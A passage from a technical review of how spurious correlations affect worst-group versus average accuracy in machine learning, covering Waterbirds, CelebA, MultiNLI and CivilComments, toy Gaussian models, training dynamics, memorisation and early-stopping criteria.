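The fall is harder to see in a plot of ordinary against shifted accuracy, which is the kind of plot Miller and colleagues drew. In the paper's main example, the training distribution is 90% majority and the shifted distribution is half and half. If $M$ and $m$ are the majority and minority accuracies, then

$$\text{ordinary} = 0.9M + 0.1m, \qquad \text{shifted} = 0.5M + 0.5m.$$

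Suppose that $m$ changes by $s$ points for each extra point of $M$. The slope in the plot of ordinary against shifted accuracy is then

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5s}{0.9 + 0.1s}.$$

With $s = -0.5$, minority accuracy falls by half a point for every point gained on the majority, but the slope is still $+0.29$. The slope turns negative only when the minority loses more than a point for each point the majority gains. The line on a balanced test set can therefore rise while minority accuracy steadily falls.

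### What the two backgrounds leave out

Liang and colleagues split Waterbirds by background alone, with water as the majority and land as the minority, so their subpopulations differ from the majority and minority groups in the usual benchmark. Each half includes both birds on their matching background and birds on the other one. The minority score therefore combines landbirds on land, where the background helps a classifier, with waterbirds on land, where it misleads one.

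The average over two groups can look fine when the worst group does badly. On land backgrounds, the hypothetical model from the previous section classified 99.5% of landbirds and 60% of waterbirds correctly. On water backgrounds, it classified 80% of landbirds and 97% of waterbirds correctly. Landbirds are far more numerous in the standard test images, so its overall accuracy there would be 90.7% on land backgrounds and 83.8% on water backgrounds. The model would appear to do better on the minority than on the majority, even though its worst-group accuracy is 60%.

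Worst-group accuracy cannot exceed the lower of the two background accuracies, so the curve sets an upper limit on it. Below that limit, it can rise or fall. If a model starts to rely more on the background, its accuracy rises for waterbirds on water and falls for landbirds on water, and the two changes partly cancel in its accuracy on water backgrounds. If each background had equal numbers of the two birds, a classifier that used only the background would score 50% on both axes but have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

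The falling stretch may also have a cause other than reliance on the background. If most birds on water are waterbirds and most birds on land are landbirds, a model that predicts "waterbird" more readily gains accuracy on water and loses it on land, even if it ignores the background.

The dataset also places only 80% of each kind of bird on its matching background, compared with 95% in the standard version by Sagawa and colleagues. The controlled experiment suggests that the bend would be stronger at 95%. The labels "majority" and "minority" are also imprecise. With an 80% match for both kinds of bird, water backgrounds outnumber land backgrounds only if more than half of the birds are waterbirds, and in the standard training set 23% are.

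The study gives good evidence that a spurious correlation can make the relation between accuracies on two parts of a dataset nonlinear, but it does not show how worst-group accuracy changes with average accuracy on Waterbirds. The 78 models of Izmailov and colleagues are more direct evidence on that question, though there are fewer of them.

### Three training methods designed for distribution shift

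ERM might produce the curve because it rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label. To check this, Liang and colleagues trained models on MetaShift with three other methods:

- group DRO;
- invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which a single classifier is the best one in every training environment;
- VREx, which penalises differences in loss between environments.

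The implementations and the ranges of settings came from DomainBed, a testbed for methods that aim to generalise to new domains. The models from each method again formed a moon shape.

The authors conclude that the phenomenon is general rather than specific to ERM, but their evidence comes from one dataset, MetaShift, which is not among the four benchmarks. The methods could also share a moon shape without sharing the same curve. A method's curve could lie well above ERM's, with higher minority accuracy at every level of majority accuracy, and that would be a real gain in robustness by the standard of Miller and colleagues.

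### Ten thousand models from twenty training methods

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built SubpopBench, a benchmark of 12 datasets, including all four discussed here. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms, an average of over 800 per dataset. Besides ERM and group DRO, the algorithms include data augmentation, methods that seek features common to all domains, and several that give rare classes more weight. For each algorithm on each dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best on validation data and repeated that one with three random seeds. They did this under three conditions, with the spurious attribute known in both the training and validation data, only in the validation data, or in neither.

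On the representative datasets they plot, worst-group accuracy rises roughly linearly with group-balanced accuracy, which they call adjusted accuracy. They consider this consistent with the results of Miller and colleagues and of Izmailov and colleagues. The agreement is looser than this suggests, because both earlier studies plotted worst-group accuracy against accuracy on the training distribution. Group-balanced accuracy already measures accuracy under distribution shift, and it correlates with worst-group accuracy partly by construction.

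Yang and colleagues also plot worst-group accuracy against worst-case precision and find the opposite trend, with models that have higher worst-group accuracy tending to have lower worst-case precision. Precision for a class is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. If a model flags 100 comments as toxic and 70 of them are, its precision for toxic comments is 70%. Worst-case precision is the lowest precision across the classes.

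All the examples in a group have the same label, so a model's accuracy on a group of toxic comments is its recall, the share of those comments that it catches. Recall doesn't measure how many harmless comments the model wrongly flags. Those errors count in the groups of harmless comments, which are so large that the errors are a small share of them.

Let $\pi$ be the share of a class in the test data, $r$ the share of that class that the model catches, and $f$ the share of all other examples that it wrongly assigns to the class. Then

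$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When the class is rare, $1-\pi$ is large, so even a small $f$ produces many false alarms relative to correct detections. Making a model more likely to predict the rare class raises $r$ but usually raises $f$ by a larger factor, so precision falls.

In the CivilComments test set, 11.4% of comments are toxic. For this test set, the table shows an invented classifier at two thresholds for calling a comment toxic. For simplicity, its error rates do not depend on whether a comment mentions an identity, and the table uses the four groups that do not overlap.

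| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments caught | 60% | 80% |
| Non-toxic comments wrongly flagged | 3% | 10% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Group-balanced accuracy | 78.5% | 85.0% |
| Precision for toxic comments | 72.0% | 50.7% |
| Raw test average | 92.8% | 88.9% |

Both columns could come from one trained model. If its toxicity scores were normally distributed in each class, with equal spread and means 2.1 standard deviations apart, moving the threshold would turn one column into the other without making the model any better at separating toxic from non-toxic comments. Even so, worst-group accuracy rises with group-balanced accuracy and falls as precision rises, the two trends that Yang and colleagues report.

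The last row matters most for the accuracy-on-the-line claim because the raw test average falls by 3.9 points while group-balanced accuracy rises by 6.5. Worst-group accuracy can therefore rise with group-balanced accuracy but fall with the raw test average across the same models.

A correlation across trained models doesn't seem enough to support Yang and colleagues' description of the conflict with precision as a fundamental trade-off. A classifier that made no errors would score 100% on both measures, and one that separated the classes better than the invented model could improve both. The negative slope more likely reflects which models are in the plot. Several of the 20 algorithms differ from ERM mainly in pushing the model towards rare classes. When the spurious attribute is unknown, the algorithms that normally balance groups balance classes instead. Much of the variation between models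 may then come from where they set the boundary between common and rare classes, and less from how well they recognise the core feature.

A model can have high worst-group accuracy and still raise many false alarms on a medical dataset such as CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays that Yang and colleagues use as an example.

### Sparser evidence for the text benchmarks

The main scatter plots of Izmailov and colleagues cover only image datasets. They also compared pretrained models on MultiNLI, where they report similar observations, and compared training methods on CivilComments. Liang and colleagues used no text datasets. SubpopBench is therefore the main source of large sets of models for both text benchmarks, but it highlights the relation between worst-group accuracy and group-balanced accuracy.

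MultiNLI may be a poor dataset for finding a trend, because most methods score about the same on it. Yang and colleagues report worst-group accuracies for 17 algorithms, tuned with the attribute unknown in both training and validation. Fifteen score between 62.4% and 66.8%, with ERM near the top at 66.4%, and the other two score 57.3% and 48.2%. A line fitted to these points would depend heavily on the two weak methods. Including the thousands of runs with poorer settings would widen the range, but a correlation that comes mostly from bad settings is little help in choosing among good ones.

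CivilComments has a wider spread in the same list, from 28.4% to 68.6%. The groups again depend on the version of the dataset. SubpopBench uses eight identities and a test set of 71,854 entries. Only 52,547 comments in the WILDS test set mention an identity, so SubpopBench apparently counts a comment once for every identity it mentions. It excludes comments that mention no identity from the average.

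Yang and colleagues also tested more directly whether average accuracy is a good guide on these datasets. For many training runs, they picked the stopping point with the highest average validation accuracy and compared its worst-group test accuracy with that of the best stopping point in hindsight. The mean gap was 18.6 points on CelebA and 13.7 on CivilComments, but only 1.9 on MetaShift. Part of each gap is unavoidable, since no rule can match a choice made in hindsight. Still, gaps this large on two of the four benchmarks show that average accuracy can be a bad criterion for choosing among versions of one model, even where it correlates with worst-group accuracy across different models.

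More recent work suggests that a close fit on a whole test set can be misleading, because accuracy is averaged over the set and a large part that follows the line can conceal a small one that does not. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) takes benchmarks on which accuracy is on the line and, without using attribute or group labels, selects subsets of their test data on which it is not. However, a search over many possible subsets will find some that break the trend by chance, and the only way to tell whether the failure is real is to test models that were not used in the search.

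## Why the relation is a line in some cases and a curve in others

Whether trained models fall on a line or a curve depends on how they differ. When they differ in how clearly they extract the same features, accuracy rises or falls in all groups together. When they differ in how much they rely on the spurious attribute, accuracy can rise in the majority groups while falling in the minority groups. A toy model with two features produces both patterns and can be solved exactly.

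### Two features and one ratio

The toy model is an illustration and does not describe any of the benchmarks. The label is $y = \pm 1$. The core feature has mean $y$, and the spurious feature has mean $y$ in the majority groups and $-y$ in the minority groups. Each has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the two features. The core weight is positive, so the weights affect the prediction only through $r$, the spurious weight divided by the core weight.

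For Waterbirds, the two features would be a network's internal measurements of the bird and the background. A better network measures both with less noise, so $\sigma$ can differ between networks given the same images.

With the core weight set to one, the score multiplied by the label has mean $1+r$ in the majority groups and $1-r$ in the minority groups. Its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{1+r^2}$ in both. The prediction is right when this product is positive, which gives

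$$
\Phi^{-1}(\text{majority}) = \frac{1+r}{\sigma\sqrt{1+r^2}}, \qquad
\Phi^{-1}(\text{minority}) = \frac{1-r}{\sigma\sqrt{1+r^2}}.
$$

The two minority groups have equal accuracy, so for any positive $r$ the minority accuracy is also the worst-group accuracy.

Suppose a set of models has the same $r$ and differs only in $\sigma$. Lowering $\sigma$ multiplies both probit accuracies by the same factor, so the models lie on a straight line of slope $(1-r)/(1+r)$. The slope is 1 if the models ignore the spurious feature, 1/3 at $r = 0.5$ and 1/9 at $r = 0.8$. Models that all rely on the spurious feature to the same degree also lie on a straight line, so a straight line doesn't show that they ignore it.

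Now suppose the models share $\sigma$ and differ in $r$. The squares of the two probit accuracies add up to $2/\sigma^2$, so the models lie on an arc of a circle. At $\sigma = 0.67$, increasing $r$ from 0 to 1 raises majority accuracy from 93.2% to 98.3% and lowers minority accuracy from 93.2% to 50%. The table shows part of that range.

| $\sigma = 0.67$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy | 97.7% | 98.2% |
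| Minority accuracy | 74.8% | 59.2% |
| Average, if the minority is 1% of the data | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Average, if the minority is 5% of the data | 96.6% | 96.3% |

Average accuracy peaks at about $r = 0.83$ with a 1% minority and at about $r = 0.51$ with a 5% minority. Below the peak, increasing $r$ raises average accuracy and lowers worst-group accuracy. Above it, increasing $r$ lowers both until $r$ reaches 1. Increasing $r$ from 0.51 to 0.83 therefore raises the average in the dataset with a 1% minority and lowers it in the one with a 5% minority. The two minority groups of Waterbirds make up 5% of its training images, but the toy model's peak may not carry over to real networks.

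*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses a similar model in which the two features can differ in strength. The best linear rule for the majority weights each feature by its strength, and the best rule for the minority uses the same weights but reverses the sign of the spurious feature's weight. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, prove a related result for linear regression. Adding a spurious feature lowers the loss on the training distribution and raises it on the shifted one if the feature's relation to the target changes enough.

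### Why training gives weight to the spurious feature

In the toy model, the core feature is noisy, so the spurious feature adds useful information and a classifier must use it to get the best average accuracy. This explanation is less convincing for Waterbirds, where the bird alone should be enough to determine the label.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, show that a classifier can learn to rely on the spurious feature even when the core features separate the classes perfectly. They sorted handwritten digits into two classes and added a two-valued feature to imitate a background colour. In training, they varied the share of images whose colour matched the class from 50% to 100%, and at test time they reversed the match. A max-margin classifier, the linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the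 classes, had lower test accuracy when the correlation in training was stronger. They trace such failures to two imbalances that a spurious correlation creates in the training data, one geometric and one statistical.

### A curve that training does not have to follow

The arc in the toy model bulges upward, whereas the curve that Liang and colleagues observed sags. Differences in $r$ alone therefore cannot explain their curve. A sagging curve can arise if models differ in both $r$ and $\sigma$, as these four invented models do:

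| Model | $\sigma$ | $r$ | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.2 | 78.4% | 70.0% |
| B | 1.2 | 0.7 | 87.7% | 58.1% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 95.9% | 62.1% |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 98.7% | 77.2% |

From A to B, the features become a little clearer, but the classifier relies far more on the spurious feature, so minority accuracy drops. From B to D, the features keep improving and minority accuracy recovers. Real training runs may or may not follow a path like this.

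Liang and colleagues use a coin-tossing argument to show that no limit on achievable accuracy forces the curve to sag. If a fair coin toss determines whether model A or model D classifies each image, the mixture scores 88.5% on the majority and 73.6% on the minority, the means of the two models' accuracies. Model B scores slightly lower on the majority and 15 points lower on the minority. Nobody would deploy the mixture, because D alone is better on both groups, but it proves that higher accuracy than B's is achievable on both groups at once.

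The argument also applies to worst-group accuracy when the two models have different worst groups, because a mixture's worst-group accuracy is at least the weighted mean of the two models' worst-group accuracies. Mixtures can therefore match or exceed every point on the straight line between two models, so the boundary of the best achievable pairs cannot sag below that line. The sagging curve must reflect which models training tends to produce.

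### Where the Gaussian theory stops applying

In the Gaussian theory of Miller and colleagues, linear classifiers fall near a line because the direction of the shift is random and independent of the classifier. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier's probit accuracy differs from the line by at most

$$
\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}},
$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\beta$ the size of the random shift and $\gamma$ the factor by which the noise grows.

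They checked this in a simulation with 100,000 dimensions. Logistic and ridge regression followed the predicted line, and so did nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which the theorem does not cover. In so many dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and a classifier's own direction is typically about 0.003. When they chose the shift to work against one particular classifier, with a cosine of −0.03, the results no longer followed the line, and that classifier deviated most.

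The toy model satisfies their assumptions except for the independence of the shift. Going from the majority to the minority reverses the mean of the spurious feature and leaves everything else unchanged. The overlap between this shift and the classifier is $-r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, or −0.45 at $r = 0.5$. In their formula, the deviation becomes

$$
-\frac{2r}{\sigma\sqrt{1+r^2}},
$$

which at $\sigma = 0.67$ is −1.33 on the probit scale, enough to take accuracy from 97.7% to 74.8%. Extra dimensions don't make this deviation vanish if training keeps turning the classifier towards the spurious feature.

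Independence is sufficient for a line but not necessary. If all models share the same $r$, the deviation is a fixed fraction of their probit accuracy on the majority, so the models still form a line, but with a lower slope. Another simulation by Miller and colleagues is consistent with this. They added 0, 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution that resembled the shifted one. The added examples improved accuracy on the shifted data and reduced ordinary accuracy, and the models trained with each amount roughly followed their own line.

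Noise, like a spurious correlation, can break the linear relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy. If the existing noise is larger in some directions than in others, adding equal noise in every direction affects some classifiers more than others. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data combined with nuisance features can make the two accuracies negatively correlated. They also proved a lower bound on the shifted error of a linear classifier under such conditions.

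Mania and Sra proposed another explanation for the lines that does not depend on Gaussian data. As Teney and colleagues summarise it, a line appears when examples are about as likely in the shifted data as in the ordinary data, and when a model rarely gets an example right that a more accurate model gets wrong. A strong spurious correlation can violate both conditions. Waterbirds on land are rare in the training images but make up all of the shifted data if the test covers only that group. A network that relies less on the background may also have lower average accuracy but still recognise waterbirds on land that a more accurate network misses.

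### Strengthening the correlation with the totals fixed

If the relation is a line when models depend on the spurious attribute to the same degree, and a curve when that degree varies, then the strength of the correlation in the training data should affect its shape. Liang and colleagues tested this on their CIFAR images of planes, birds, cars and horses, where the label is air or land and the spurious attribute is vehicle or animal.

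The experiment used four training sets with increasingly strong correlations. Each had 10,000 images, with 5,000 in each class and a total of 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. Given these totals, the number of planes determines the other three counts. The table gives two example combinations that satisfy the totals, which may not match the sets in the experiment.

| | Planes | Birds | Cars | Horses |
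|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 3,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Strong correlation | 4,500 | 500 | 1,500 | 3,500 |

As the correlation grew stronger, the relation between accuracy on vehicles and accuracy on animals became more curved. The evaluation data, the size of the training set, the balance of the classes, and the balance of vehicles and animals all stayed the same, so they cannot explain this change.

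The size of the rarest group did vary, though. In the table, the number of birds falls from 2,000 with no correlation to 500 with a strong one. With fixed totals, a stronger correlation always makes birds and cars rarer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the correlation from the effect of having few examples that contradict it. The distinction may matter little for Waterbirds, since its minority groups are small and also contradict the correlation.

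The relation can curve even when subpopulations are balanced. Liang and colleagues found a curved relation on PACS with equal numbers of cartoons, photographs and sketches. But that result alone is weak evidence against the accuracy-on-the-line claim, because a relation that is straight on probit axes also curves on raw accuracy axes.

### The theorem behind the curved relation

Liang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain their results. Let $Y$ be the label, $Z$ the subpopulation and $X$ the input. They assume that the subpopulation influences the label and that the input then depends only on the label. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of the two classes that belong to the majority subpopulation, the gap in accuracy between the subpopulations is

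$$
\frac{P(Y=1)\,P(Y=0)}{P(Z=1)\,P(Z=0)}\;|\pi_1-\pi_0|\;|\text{TPR}-\text{TNR}|,
$$

where TPR and TNR are the model's accuracies on the two classes. With the strong correlation in the table above, a model that is right on 95% of air images and 85% of land images would have a gap of 6.25 points. The gap arises because vehicles and animals contain different shares of the easier class.

The assumption about the input fails on these benchmarks. It implies that waterbird photographs look the same on average whether the background is water or land, but the background is part of the photograph. If the assumption held, a model would be equally accurate on waterbirds against either background. In real results, accuracy can differ widely between groups with the same label. For example, the CelebA network of Le and colleagues was far more accurate on blond women than on blond men.

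The theorem also fits the controlled experiment less well than Liang and colleagues suggest. Its $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ describe the evaluation data, but the experiment changed only the training data. With fixed evaluation data, the gap can grow only if the model's accuracies on the two classes move further apart, and the theorem does not explain why a stronger training correlation would cause that.

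Liang and colleagues suggest that the relation is curved because different models may resemble one model with different decision thresholds. Such models lie on an ROC curve, which shows how accuracy on one class changes with accuracy on the other as the threshold moves. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. A more serious problem is that the observed curve bends inward where accuracy on one subpopulation falls as accuracy on the other rises. An ROC curve normally bulges outward, and under their assumption accuracy on each subpopulation is a weighted mean of the two class accuracies, so the curve should bulge outward there too.

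Their simulation comes closer to the benchmarks because its inputs include spurious features. They generated 3,000 training examples with noisy core features and much cleaner spurious ones, then trained logistic regression models with many settings. The results formed a sagging curve that bent more when they added spurious features or increased the majority's share from 50% to 90%. But the models clustered near 100% accuracy on both groups once training had converged, so the simulated curve depends on models that had not finished training, unlike the curves on real images.

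### How a mixed set of models can hide a conflict

Combining very different networks in one plot can hide a trade-off between the two accuracies that exists within individual networks. Teney and colleagues showed this on Camelyon17-WILDS, the tumour dataset with a new hospital at test time. They took ten pretrained networks and refitted the last layer of each by ERM with ten random seeds, for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For most of the networks, accuracy at the new hospital fell as ordinary accuracy rose, although ordinary accuracy varied little. When they pooled the networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs, the points formed a vertical band and the downward trend was no longer visible.

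In the toy model, average and worst-group accuracy also rise together if networks differ greatly in $\sigma$ and only slightly in $r$, because the differences in $\sigma$ dominate the plot. The upward trend that Izmailov and colleagues found across 78 varied networks is therefore compatible with a trade-off between the two accuracies when a developer adjusts a single network.

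## Worst-group accuracy over the course of standard training

During a single ERM run, worst-group accuracy can shift by tens of percentage points while average accuracy barely changes. Sagawa and colleagues trained each network for a short time and for a long time with the same settings, so their two sets of scores approximate the scores at two points in one run.

| Benchmark | Epochs | Average, training | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
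|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1 | 86.2% | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| | 300 | 100.0% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
| | 50 | 100.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 3 | 91.5% | 82.8% | 78.6% | 66.0% |
| | 20 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |

After one epoch on the image benchmarks, average training accuracy is below average test accuracy, presumably because the training average includes predictions from early in the epoch, when the weights were still changing fast.

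On Waterbirds, longer training raises average accuracy by 3.5 points and worst-group accuracy by 53 points. On CelebA, it raises worst-group accuracy by 16 points but average accuracy by only 0.2, which is about the average's standard error (0.16 points). Most of that 0.2 comes from the worst group, blond men, who make up 0.9% of the images and so add 0.14 points to the average. A developer who watched only average accuracy would see no reason to continue past the first epoch. The line that Izmailov and colleagues fitted across 78 CelebA networks has a slope of 3.9, so it would predict a worst-group gain of 0.8 points rather than 16.

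Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI looks flat partly because the first score comes after three epochs. With the batch sizes that Sagawa and colleagues used, that is about 19,300 weight updates, compared with about 38 for one epoch on Waterbirds and 1,270 for one epoch on CelebA. Any early rise on MultiNLI was probably over before the first score.

### Why the background comes first

After 38 updates, the Waterbirds network had 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% worst-group accuracy, close to the 95.0% and 0% of a classifier that uses only the background. But the network may have learned more than the background. Landbirds make up 77% of the training images, and a network that labeled most doubtful birds as landbirds could have the same two scores while correctly classifying 80% of landbirds on water.

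Nagarajan and colleagues explain why gradient descent picks up a spurious feature at the start of training, even if the core feature alone predicts the label perfectly. In their simplest case, the core feature equals the label $y = \pm 1$, and the spurious feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. A linear classifier starts with both weights at zero, so every example has the same loss and the same influence on the first update. That update makes the spurious weight $2p-1$ times the core weight, or 0.9 times at the 95% correlation of Waterbirds.

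What happens next has an exact solution if training is continuous and the loss is $e^{-\text{margin}}$, where the margin is the label times the classifier's score. With core weight $a$ and spurious weight $b$, the margins after training time $t$ are

$$
\text{majority: } a+b=\ln(1+2pt), \qquad \text{minority: } a-b=\ln\bigl(1+2(1-p)t\bigr).
$$

| Training time $t$, at $p=0.95$ | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
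|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority margin | 1.06 | 3.00 | 5.25 | 7.55 |
| Minority margin | 0.10 | 0.69 | 2.40 | 4.62 |
| Spurious weight divided by core weight | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The spurious weight levels off at $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 1.47, and never shrinks. The core weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically, so each further reduction in the ratio of spurious to core weight takes far longer than the one before. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that in a wider class of tasks the ratio falls at a rate of $1/\ln t$, and that it falls more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger.

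They also tested this on neural networks. They made a control dataset with equal numbers of majority and minority images, then duplicated the majority images until they outnumbered the minority images ten to one. The duplicates added no new images to fit, so only the proportions changed. Networks trained on the skewed set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature at test time, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

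In the exact solution, where the spurious feature takes values of $\pm 1$, the minority margin rises from the start. If the values are $\pm B$ instead, the margin initially changes at the rate $1-(2p-1)B^2$, which is negative at $p=0.95$ once $B$ exceeds about 1.05, so a slightly stronger spurious feature makes the margin fall at first. It recovers later because majority examples that the classifier already fits no longer push the spurious weight up. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar pattern for early training, in which the majority margin rises immediately and then slows, while the minority margin can accelerate if the spurious signal is strong enough.

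In a run of this kind, minority accuracy would fall and then rise, much like the curve Liang and colleagues found across separately trained models. The similarity may be a coincidence, because they compared models trained for the same number of epochs and did not study how a single model's accuracy changes during training.

### How complexity sets the order of learning

The two-feature example treats both features as equally easy to compute, but real features differ, since blue water is presumably easier to detect than the shape of a grebe. To control this difference, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built datasets from strings of +1s and −1s. In one version, each feature is a parity, the product of a fixed set of these values. Parities of more values are harder to learn. For example, the core feature might be the product of ten values and the spurious feature the product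 of four others. The researchers also chose the share of examples on which the two features agree.

They trained small two-layer networks on a constant supply of fresh examples, which rules out memorisation. They measured how long a network took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on group-balanced data (a group-balanced accuracy of 97.5%). Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core one caused a delay. The strength of the spurious correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which training time rose sharply. Even at 99% agreement, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

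With a limited training set, slower learning of the core feature led to worse performance. The benchmarks also have limited training sets, and a network can memorize the training examples it still gets wrong before it has learned the core feature well. Almost no loss is then left to drive further learning.

Qiu and colleagues show that the first two of the three stages of training (learning the background, learning the bird and memorising the exceptions) can overlap. In a second kind of dataset, where simple parts of each feature help the network to learn more complex parts, networks learned the core and spurious features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues consider this kind of dataset more representative of real data. Networks also kept the spurious feature after they had learned the core one, mostly in separate neurons. This agrees with the exact solution above, in which the core weight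 outgrows the spurious weight but does not remove it.

Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, varied how early in training networks learn a spurious feature in images. Their dataset, SpuCoSun, has four classes and sixteen groups. In one version, networks learn the spurious feature early because it varies little from image to image. In the other, it varies more and networks learn it later, though still before the core feature.

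| ERM on SpuCoSun | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature learned early | 96.7% | 21.9% |
| Spurious feature learned later | 96.0% | 29.3% |

The early version has higher average accuracy but lower worst-group accuracy. The worst-group difference is 7.4 points, about twice the larger of the two reported standard deviations (3.5 points). It may not be due to timing alone, because a more varied feature could be a less reliable cue throughout training. Joshi and colleagues also report that methods that find minority examples through a network's early mistakes perform worse when the spurious feature comes later.

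### Fitting rare examples without learning from them

The networks of Sagawa and colleagues ended up fitting almost every training example, but the benchmarks differed greatly in how much of this improvement carried over to new examples. Between the two stages, worst-group test accuracy rose by 0.57 points for each point gained in worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds, and by 0.19 points on CelebA. On MultiNLI, worst-group training accuracy rose by 21 points, but test accuracy did not rise. The late gains on MultiNLI therefore look like pure memorisation, whereas the Waterbirds network must have learned something general about birds after the first epoch.

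Small groups give a network fewer examples to generalise from. Sagawa and colleagues approximate the gap between training and test loss in a group of $n_g$ examples by $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $C$ is a tuned constant. By this approximation, the gap on Waterbirds is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. However, group size does not fully explain the differences between datasets. CelebA has 25 times as many blond men in training as Waterbirds has waterbirds on land, yet its final gap between training and test worst-group accuracy is 59 points, against 40 on Waterbirds.

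The geometric argument of Nagarajan and colleagues suggests why a network might memorise the exceptions when it could use the core feature for everything. In their experiments, a linear classifier needed larger weights to separate more examples by a fixed margin. Relying on the core features alone means separating the whole training set with them. The alternative is to let the background handle the majority and use the core features only to correct the few minority examples. Let $\rho$ be the size of the weights that would separate the minority alone, divided by the size of those that would separate everything, using core features in both cases. If the spurious feature takes the values ±1, the weight on it in a max-margin classifier is at least

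$$
1-2\sqrt{\rho}.
$$

At $\rho = 0.04$, the weight must be at least 0.6. The bound is uninformative once $\rho$ exceeds 0.25, so it proves reliance on the spurious feature only when the minority is much easier to separate than the full dataset. A correction that fits 56 images is not guaranteed to work on new images of waterbirds in forests.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of such corrections inside a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. It measured how strongly each group's loss depended on each channel, a unit of a convolutional layer, and then switched off the one, two or three most influential channels for that group. Training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 percentage points in the minority groups (22 of the 184 landbirds on water) and by at most 2.15 points in the majority groups.

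This alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because if the network is less certain about minority examples, almost any disturbance will change more of those predictions. Better evidence is that minority accuracy dropped on the training set but stayed relatively stable on the test set, as one would expect if the channels mainly stored details of particular training images.

The network also had not finished fitting its training data:

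| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

The model's error rate on landbirds on water was 52% in training and 64% in testing. Most of its test error in that group therefore came from failing to fit the training data, and memorisation can explain only the remaining 12 points. In the fully trained network of Sagawa and colleagues, the gap between training and test accounts for all of the error.

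*FairDropout* (2025) traces the memorisation of individual examples to particular neurons. Changing the prediction for a minority example required switching off fewer neurons than for a majority one. Removing the minority example's neurons also reduced worst-group training accuracy less than removing the critical neurons of other examples, which suggests that they mattered more for single examples than for the group. In about 75% of cases, removing them improved worst-group test accuracy. Some of what a network stores about one minority example therefore seems to harm its predictions on others.

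### Choosing when to stop

In SubpopBench, stopping at the highest average validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 18.6 points lower on CelebA and 13.7 points lower on CivilComments than the best stopping point in hindsight. Among the other criteria Yang and colleagues tested, stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy (the lower of the two class accuracies on these datasets) left gaps of only 5.0 and 3.2 points.

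Worst-class accuracy needs only class labels, and *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses it when group labels are unavailable. Yang and colleagues report a mean loss of 2.4 points with this criterion and 10.2 points with average accuracy across all 12 datasets.

The table compares the two criteria on eight of the datasets, including three medical ones, CheXpert and CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) and MIMICNotes (clinical notes). Cramér's V measures how strongly the attribute is associated with the label, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Class imbalance is the share of the largest class minus that of the smallest.

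| Dataset | Cramér's V | Class imbalance | Points lost, average accuracy | Points lost, worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.03 | 0.80 | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| MIMICNotes | 0.01 | 0.81 | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| CelebA | 0.31 | 0.70 | 18.6 | 5.0 |
| CivilComments | 0.19 | 0.65 | 13.7 | 3.2 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.32 | 0.97 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 0.54 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| MultiNLI | 0.25 | 0.00 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
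| MetaShift | 0.41 | 0.13 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Except on CXRMultisite, the advantage of worst-class accuracy follows class imbalance much more closely than it follows the spurious correlation. It is largest on CheXpert and MIMICNotes, where the attribute barely predicts the label. Average accuracy seems to fail as a stopping criterion mainly because it gives too little weight to the rare class.

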